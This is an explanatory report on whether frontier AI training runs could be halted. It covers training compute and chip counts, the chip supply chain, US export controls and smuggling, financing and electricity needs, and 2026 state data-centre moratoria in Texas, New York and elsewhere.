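# Whether frontier AI training runs can be halted, and what a halt would and would not prevent

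## What is a training run, and what would it mean to halt one?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or changes an existing one. Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, take months to train on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Very few organisations can assemble that much hardware. Researchers who fear what more capable systems might do have proposed stopping such runs, either for a fixed period or until developers can show that the results will be safe. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In September 2026, according to the science magazine Nautilus, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a milder measure, slowing training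 so that safety measures could catch up. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to impose even a slowdown.

A halt is a stop to new training runs above some stated size, whoever orders it, and a pause is a halt intended to be temporary. Pacing, the chief executives' word, means slowing development without stopping it. In public debate, people often confuse a halt with a ban on publishing models or a ban on using them, but computers do quite different work in each case.

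### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds with the user's input to produce an output. An automated process sets these numbers. There are hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list is an ordinary computer file. For the top open models it is about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

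Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access. People use "release" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion. When OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, customers gained the right to send it requests, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines.

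The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The computer takes a stretch of text, cut into fragments called tokens, and uses the current weights to predict each next token. It then measures the error, works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. The chips share the work and must constantly exchange their corrections, so a large run needs very fast links between them as well as fast arithmetic.

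Post-training is the later stages of training, which shape and extend what the pretrained model can do. Some of it repeats the pretraining procedure on smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining, but its share has grown. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used in AI, found that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and expected OpenAI to return to larger totals once it had learned how to scale post-training productively.

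Inference is running a trained model to get output from it. The weights do not change, so there is no backward pass, and the computation falls to about two FLOP per weight per token. Memory is usually the bottleneck, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token and does very little arithmetic on them before it needs the next batch. An investor's account, Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, puts this at one or two operations per byte fetched when the chip is serving few users at once, against the two or three hundred it could perform. Epoch AI has therefore begun to compare inference chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by raw speed, in an index dated to November 2026 in its *Our latest work*. Today's chips can do both training and inference. The difference in workload makes it conceivable to build an inference-only chip, which would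 run models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones.

Reinforcement learning muddies the line somewhat, since generating the attempts is itself inference. The test is whether the weights change as a result.

### How many chips a large run takes

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Analysts often state the size of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

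total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The third term is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the run achieves 40% of that peak, and it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip then contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.5×10^21 FLOP, so the run would need about 145,000 chips.

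Epoch AI, in its study of the resources behind Grok 4, estimates that training used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Over 100 days, those hours would require about 102,000 chips. This is fewer than calculated above because it implies that each chip did about 5.6×10^14 useful operations per second, rather than the assumed 4×10^14. Either figure could be right, since Epoch AI warns that its inputs rest largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Both chip counts are within the tens to hundreds of thousands that frontier projects need, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

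A developer with fewer chips could in principle run them for longer, but runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, according to Epoch AI's analysis of training times. Even spread over 270 days, the Grok 4 run would need about 54,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run, on ten gigawatts of hardware with a combined peak of 2×10^22 FLOP per second. At 30% use for about 100 days, that hardware would deliver 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used for Grok 4. The hypothetical model uses 4 trillion of its weights for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives nearly the same total, 4.8×10^28 FLOP.

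These totals count only the final run. Developers first run experiments to find out which methods are worth the money, and these use "a lot of total compute", Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. A halt that caps the size of a single run therefore covers only part of what a laboratory does with its chips.

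There appears to be no published estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026. Developers mostly treat the figure as a trade secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) noted when it asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence. Epoch AI used a remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train to estimate that the model took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range. It labels its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 speculative.

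OpenAI has disclosed that Astra's training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, repeated the number of chips in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but would not discuss the model's internal details. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the run probably took four to six months. If so, 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 would have performed 4×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists newer chips at the first Stargate site that are more than twice as fast, which would bring the total to around 10^27 FLOP or more. That total is a guess based on another guess, but it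 suggests that Astra's run was at least as large as Grok 4's.

### What it takes to run the result

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett compares the 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs needed to train a frontier model with the single cluster of only a few needed to run it. Even the giant model in Epoch AI's thought experiment would need only about 8×10^15 FLOP to write a thousand tokens, which one H100 at full speed could do in eight seconds. Models are run on several chips mainly because the weights do not fit in the memory of one.

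Serving the public takes more hardware because the company must run many copies of its models at once. Brockman speaks of a billion people using ChatGPT, and inference on that scale can fill whole data centres. But each copy runs independently, so someone who wants one for private use needs only enough hardware for that copy, whereas training a hundred-thousandth of a frontier model would produce nothing useful. Because of this asymmetry, Barnett expects governments to find training much easier to restrain than inference, though he adds that the difference depends on how AI is currently built and might become less clear.

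### Who might order a halt, and what it would stop

A company can halt its own runs. A state can forbid runs within its borders, and several states can agree to forbid them and to check on one another. The 2023 letter addressed companies. Scher and colleagues want an agreement among states, led by the United States and China, with the limit set as a compute threshold, a ceiling on the total FLOP used in training. Their draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the formula above, 10^24 FLOP is about 290 chips running for 100 days, or one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run. Fithian and his co-author, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describe a halt of perhaps ten years that both countries would join provided each could confirm the other's compliance. Enforcement in such plans depends on chokepoints, which are inputs that a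 run needs and that few suppliers control. Advanced chips are the main one.

All three plans leave existing models in use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does too. It lists inference on existing models as a permitted use of chips and large-scale training as a prohibited one.

A cap on FLOP does not set a fixed limit on what a model can do. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, reduces the compute a given capability requires. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities with less compute. If chips and methods keep improving while training is halted, they create an overhang, meaning room for fast progress once the restriction ends. Some researchers also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which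 then do the same.

A hypothetical case shows how much the three measures differ. Marlow, a company in California, sells access to a closed model and has reserved 150,000 chips to train its successor. Tindal, a company in Singapore, published a model's weights online last spring and plans to release the weights of a newer, already trained model next month. A hospital in Porto downloaded Tindal's first model and runs it on eight chips on site to summarise patients' notes.

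A halt on large training runs stops Marlow's engineers from starting the successor. Marlow keeps selling its current model, Tindal uploads its new weights on schedule, and the hospital carries on as before. If a doctor there adjusts the weights to suit the hospital's records, she is also conducting a training run, but one far below any limit under discussion. Her eight chips, if they were H100s, would need about 5,000 years to repeat the run behind Grok 4.

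Marlow can still train under a ban on releasing weights, because it never planned to publish anything. Tindal has to cancel its upload, so the people who would have downloaded the new model can't get it, though the hospital still has the old one.

A ban on running weights that people already hold would apply to the hospital and to every other owner of a copy, most of whom Tindal could not name. Marlow could still train its successor model and Tindal could still publish its new weights, but nobody who downloaded those weights could lawfully run them.

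## Can control of chips stop a large training run?

A halt on large training runs is the easiest of the three measures to enforce through hardware. Marlow's engineers can't start on their successor model without about 150,000 chips, and a government that controls the chips doesn't need to read their code. It can act at the factories that make new chips or at the data centres that hold those already sold. Control is much stronger at the factories, and most of the disagreement about feasibility concerns the chips already sold.

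### The supply chain

Chipmaking machines print circuits on a silicon disc, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which glass absorbs, so the printing machine focuses it with mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells such machines, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors, as three Berkeley academics point out in a column for Mint. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. It weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues for a worldwide halt. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that five companies make the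 vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research.

The machines go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that the five main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which all rely on TSMC, supplied 97% of it. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories and could take over some of the work, but they would need years to adapt the designs and add capacity. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and reached volume production there only at the end of 2024.

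Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They have little to spare. McGuire says AI chips take so much of the world's memory output that phones, televisions and computers have become more expensive. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a densely wired base. TSMC does most of this work too, but contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor do similar work, so a determined buyer could probably find another packager sooner than it could replace the foundry or the lithography machines.

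Chip design has the most competition. Nvidia had 65.5% of the computing power shipped in that quarter, Google 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Google and Amazon started in other businesses, so a rich company can evidently enter the field within some years. But a design is of little use without a foundry to make the chip, and foundries depend on American equipment. The US government uses that dependence to claim legal authority over chips made abroad. According to McGuire, the first Trump administration developed this method in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the Biden administration then extended it from one company to a whole country.

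If Anyone Builds It says that replicating the whole chip supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. Barnett reaches a similar conclusion because new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Both sources argue that governments should keep the power to stop AI development, and neither estimates how long each step would take. But China has had strong reasons to hurry since 2022, and there is still only one supplier of EUV machines.

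Because so few factories make AI chips, inspectors could check a production stop fairly easily. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that although AI chips share production lines with phone chips, the two differ enough for an inspector to tell which a line is making. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking key materials, keeping a worldwide register of chips and setting production quotas. It says that some of its other mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

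### The chips already sold

Stopping production would freeze the number of chips in the world, which is already very large. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together need over 10 gigawatts of power (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running. The lower figure assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. If that is right, about 4 million more would have come online even if all production had stopped at the end of 2025.

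A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100s, less than 1% of the chips running at the time. To prevent even one such run, a halt therefore has to account for more than 99% of those chips, or at least ensure that nobody can gather the rest in one place with fast links.

Waiting for the chips to wear out would take a long time, because most of them are new. Worldwide capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis. At that rate, about 70% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and the total at the end of 2026 would be around 65 million H100-equivalents. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, based on when they expect better chips to make the old ones uneconomic. If no better chips were coming, owners would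 have good reason to keep the old ones longer.

Ownership of AI chips is fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies had just over 5%, by the count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The remaining 24% or so belonged to smaller cloud companies, xAI and a large group that Epoch AI labels "Other". These estimates come from company disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that they cover who owns the chips but not where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build data centers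 abroad.

An order from Washington to five companies would thus cover most of the stock. It would also cover much of what frontier developers use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and their suppliers could cut them off. But frontier developers use only a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, under 40% of the AI computing power running worldwide. Much of the rest recommends videos and advertisements or serves other cloud customers. A halt covering only the five leading developers would leave more than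 half of the world's AI computing power available for someone else's training run.

Barnett thinks governments would find new chips much easier to track than chips already installed. Smuggled chips lack the sales records that investigators would normally follow. States that expect a halt might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. The Berkeley academics concede that a pause might fail if too many existing chips were left out of a census. After the census, they would gradually replace the existing chips with inference-only ones. Until all were replaced, a halt would also need some way to check what the counted chips were doing.

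### Export controls on China

The closest real test of chip control is the US attempt, since October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. It differs from a halt because it targets one country while others keep buying them.

US rules on chip exports to China have changed several times. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December it agreed to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. Since January 2026 officials have decided on H200 applications case by case. Exports to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and a third party in the United States must test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer and faster generations still cannot be exported to China.

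By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were low even though Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

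Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be about 80,000 chips. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figure unless Nvidia had yet to book most of them as sold. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused to take them by then anyway. Beijing wants its technology companies to use domestic processors, and in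 2026 it did at least as much as Washington to keep H200s out of China.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which American rules did not clearly forbid. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). One Singapore company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). At the H100's price, that is up to 150,000 chips, about as many as the Grok 4 run needed. American prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed over suspected smuggling but have announced no charges against it.

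Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Over 100 days at 40% utilization, 750 H100s would perform about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, half a percent of the Grok 4 run, so the limit is far below the scale of a frontier training run. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

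The rule extends to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator of a foreign data centre needs American permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Losing access to the next generation of chips is a serious threat to a data centre that wants to grow. The threat would not work under a halt on production, because nobody would be getting new chips, and governments would need another way to put pressure on the owners of old ones.

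Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, potentially a third of the country's computing power. If Epoch AI's 5% figure is right, Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million, so the smuggled share would be between a fifth and three-fifths. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half. Even 1.6 million is less than a third of what Google owns, which supports Epoch AI's view that smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap with the largest American companies.

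Governments have increased enforcement against chip smuggling. The United States has charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 advanced servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so even if each chip counts as three H100s, the case amounts to about 1% of the lowest smuggling estimate.

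China still makes few AI chips. Its foundries have no EUV machines and print the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. Huawei nevertheless overtook Nvidia in the year to April 2026 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which Epoch AI warns may not match real performance. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or about 530,000 a year at that rate. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide more computing power than a year of that output.

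### Slowing a state and stopping one

The table compares these quantities with what a large run needs. Its last column divides each by the 145,000 chips from the Grok 4 calculation. The result is an upper limit, because it assumes the owner could connect all the chips and had no other use for them.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Grok 4-sized runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Running worldwide, end of 2025 | 16 million | 110 |
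| Owned by Google | 5 million | 34 |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.7 million | 12 |
| Bought legally by Chinese companies | about 1 million | 7 |
| H200s and similar chips approved for Chinese-linked companies by May 2026 | about 0.9 million | 6 |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 2 to 11 |
| Shipped by Huawei in the last quarter of 2025 | 0.13 million | 1 |

The controls have very probably slowed China down. Its share of the world's computing power has fallen, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers complain that they lack chips. McGuire is certain that China would otherwise have built some of the largest data centres in the world, because it has scaled up almost everything else it makes. But after more than three years of controls, Chinese companies owned enough chips for several runs the size of Grok 4's, not counting smuggled ones. The podcast's host, Sebastian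 Mallaby, once supported the policy but began to doubt it when DeepSeek produced an impressive model in early 2025. He now estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones.

McGuire replies that the controls were always meant to hurt more over time. If each generation of models takes several times as many chips as the last, a country with a limited supply falls further behind every year. This is a reasonable argument about a race, but it doesn't apply to a halt. Under a halt, the most capable models stay at roughly the same level, so the number of chips needed to match or overtake them stops rising. A hidden stock of chips could therefore still be big enough for a forbidden run in three years' time, even if it would have been too small to matter by then had the race continued.

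China's case does not prove that chip control fails. The United States left the chip rental market open for years, allowed sales of weaker chips to China throughout, and approved the sale of nearly 900,000 stronger ones, so nobody knows how well a strict and consistent policy would have worked. China has resisted controls that hold it back while its rival goes ahead, and it might behave differently under a halt that bound both countries. But the United States would then have to impose on its own companies, which own most of the chips, a restriction that it has so far applied only to other countries.

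### Whether the chokepoint is weakening

Those who think the chokepoint is strong argue mainly from the number of chips a large run needs. The Berkeley academics argue that training well beyond Astra's level would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to persuade the world throughout that the chips were doing ordinary commercial work. Chips in those quantities come from very few factories, and every legal sale leaves records with the manufacturer, the server assembler and the buyer. The academics accept that an evader training a small model on one computer might escape detection entirely.

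This argument is much stronger for a limit near today's frontier than for a low one. In 100 days, about 290 H100s could reach the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The servers in the Taiwanese case alone held more than three times that many chips.

Chips are also becoming more dispersed. Most are still in American data centres, but Barnett notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Enforcing a halt would then mean finding more chips with the help of more governments, which makes it more likely that someone keeps enough for a training run. Barnett wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a few places. Some governments have begun to track chips more closely. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would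 have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

Huawei's output is the most serious weakness in any plan that relies on the United States and its allies alone. These countries could cut off about 97% of the supply of new AI chips by stopping production at TSMC, but Huawei would still make enough for a Grok 4-sized cluster roughly every three months. If China joined, the two sides would control practically all the factories that make these chips, and the growth in computing power could end within months. They would still have to find and monitor the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold.

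## Can control of money, electricity and buildings stop one?

Chips that have already been sold are expensive, and they need buildings and electricity to run. A government that can't recall them could still refuse permits for new data centres, disconnect existing ones, or discourage investors from paying for either. Several American states considered or imposed limits on new data centres in 2026, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills and water, but their experience is useful evidence of how such measures would work in a halt.

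### Who can pay for a run

At $30,000 each, the 145,000 H100s in the Grok 4 calculation would cost about $4.4 billion, before spending on land, buildings or cooling. Whole sites can cost several times as much. SpaceX appears to have received a Texas permit in November for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper on how AI investment might collapse, puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, so neither could have paid for such a project from that year's sales.

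A few very large companies can afford projects the size of Starbase. In March, Ramzanali put the expected 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. Tom's Hardware later reported that the first four alone planned to spend about $725 billion, enough for 30 such projects.

Cloud companies and chipmakers are also among the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramzanali describes the arrangement as circular because a supplier buys shares in a developer, which spends the money on the supplier's chips or computing services. Because the developers rent their chips, one company can both invest in them and own the chips they use. Early in 2026, OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in until 2030, and Anthropic expected no profit before 2029. Those forecasts may be out of date, since Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised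 revenue above $65 billion by the end of July.

Cutting off investment would stop new sites much more easily than new runs. The Grok 4 run cost $490 million, less than a thousandth of what the four largest buyers planned to spend in 2026. A company that already owns the chips pays even less in cash. The electricity for that run would cost about $25 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Beyond that, the company would mainly give up the income the chips could have earned from customers.

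A financial crash could slow training without any government order. Ramzanali expects that the big cloud companies would then stop building data centres and cut research. But the finished buildings would remain, and he wants Congress to turn abandoned ones into a public computing service. If bankrupt owners sold their chips cheaply, someone who can't afford a large run today might be able to pay for one.

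Financial records may be more useful for finding chips than for stopping runs. Fithian told Nautilus that a business buying $10 million of computer equipment almost always declares it to claim a large tax deduction. That sum buys about 330 H100s, and 290 could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit in 100 days. Tax records could therefore reveal quite small clusters, though they wouldn't help much with a secret government project.

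### What a large site needs

Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or a steady 130 megawatts over 100 days. That would supply roughly 100,000 to 130,000 homes, by the conversion in Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026). Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove with air or water. Epoch AI's count of chip-hours implies about 102,000 chips over those 100 days, fewer than the 145,000 calculated from the run's total FLOP. Epoch AI's figures work out to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers, network links and cooling.

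A developer that wants this much power from the grid must first wait for engineers to study whether the lines can carry it, and often for new lines and substations. It can instead build a power station on site. Constructing the data center also takes time. Work on OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, and in September 2026 Oracle told investors that six of its eight buildings had been delivered. According to Kern, Epoch AI puts those six at 618 megawatts, nearly five times the average power of the Grok 4 run.

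Sites this large are hard to hide. Fithian describes the Stargate site as larger than Central Park. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its September 2026 ranking put xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also estimated that the last two Abilene buildings came online around 1 November, which Oracle had not confirmed. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

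Smaller clusters are also harder to spot. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 290 H100s would draw about 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors relying on satellites and power connections would therefore be good at catching violations of a limit near today's frontier, but bad at catching violations of a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres trying to connect to the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand. Much of this was speculative, and the state's utility regulator doubted that all of it would be built. That day, ERCOT stopped approving connections for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September, Abbott also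 told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

Neither order shut down a running site. The letter from Abbott (2026) covers data centres "advancing through ERCOT’s interconnection process", which excludes those already connected. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the audit was "not a moratorium on data center development". The grid order might also not apply to projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those generating all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). OpenAI's Abilene campus grew during the pause, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

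The permit order was also hard to enforce. Campaigners found that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency said it suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. It resumed normal permitting on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's order and more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to report its findings. At the end of November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

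By early December, 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's audit questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Those that refused could have lost their connection. ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, but only six projects had agreed by 3 December. Regulators seem to get much better cooperation from owners who still need something from them. That would be a problem in a halt, because the owners of running data centres already have their connections.

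Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a data-centre moratorium after she takes office in January.

### Other moratoria

New York has the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for them while officials prepare new standards, which she expects to take about a year. The order covers new construction and expansion, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). More than 130 data centres already operate in the state, and projects whose applications were complete by 14 July may proceed, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. A stricter bill was still on its way to Hochul in December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium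 Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centers in April, but the governor vetoed it, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). By July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium, according to Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026). Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, endorsed a national pause, but most of his party had not. Dozens of towns and counties have acted on their own. St. Charles, Missouri, banned construction for a year in August 2025, while Hood County, Texas, rejected a ban after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

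More may follow in 2027. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to issue an order on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus intended for Oracle and OpenAI, is in the state. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has so far backed tighter regulation, while campaigners want a moratorium, according to Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026).

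| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on running sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid pause | New connections of 75 MW or more | No public sign that it has ended | None |
| Texas permit pause | Environmental permits for data centres | Ended 16 November | None, unless they needed a new permit |
| New York order | New sites and expansions of 50 MW or more | In force | Expansion only |
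| New York bill | New sites of 20 MW or more | Awaiting the governor's decision | No shutdown, but possible changes to power and water rates |
| Maine bill | New sites of 20 MW or more, until November 2027 | Vetoed | None |
| New Mexico order | New large projects | Promised | None |
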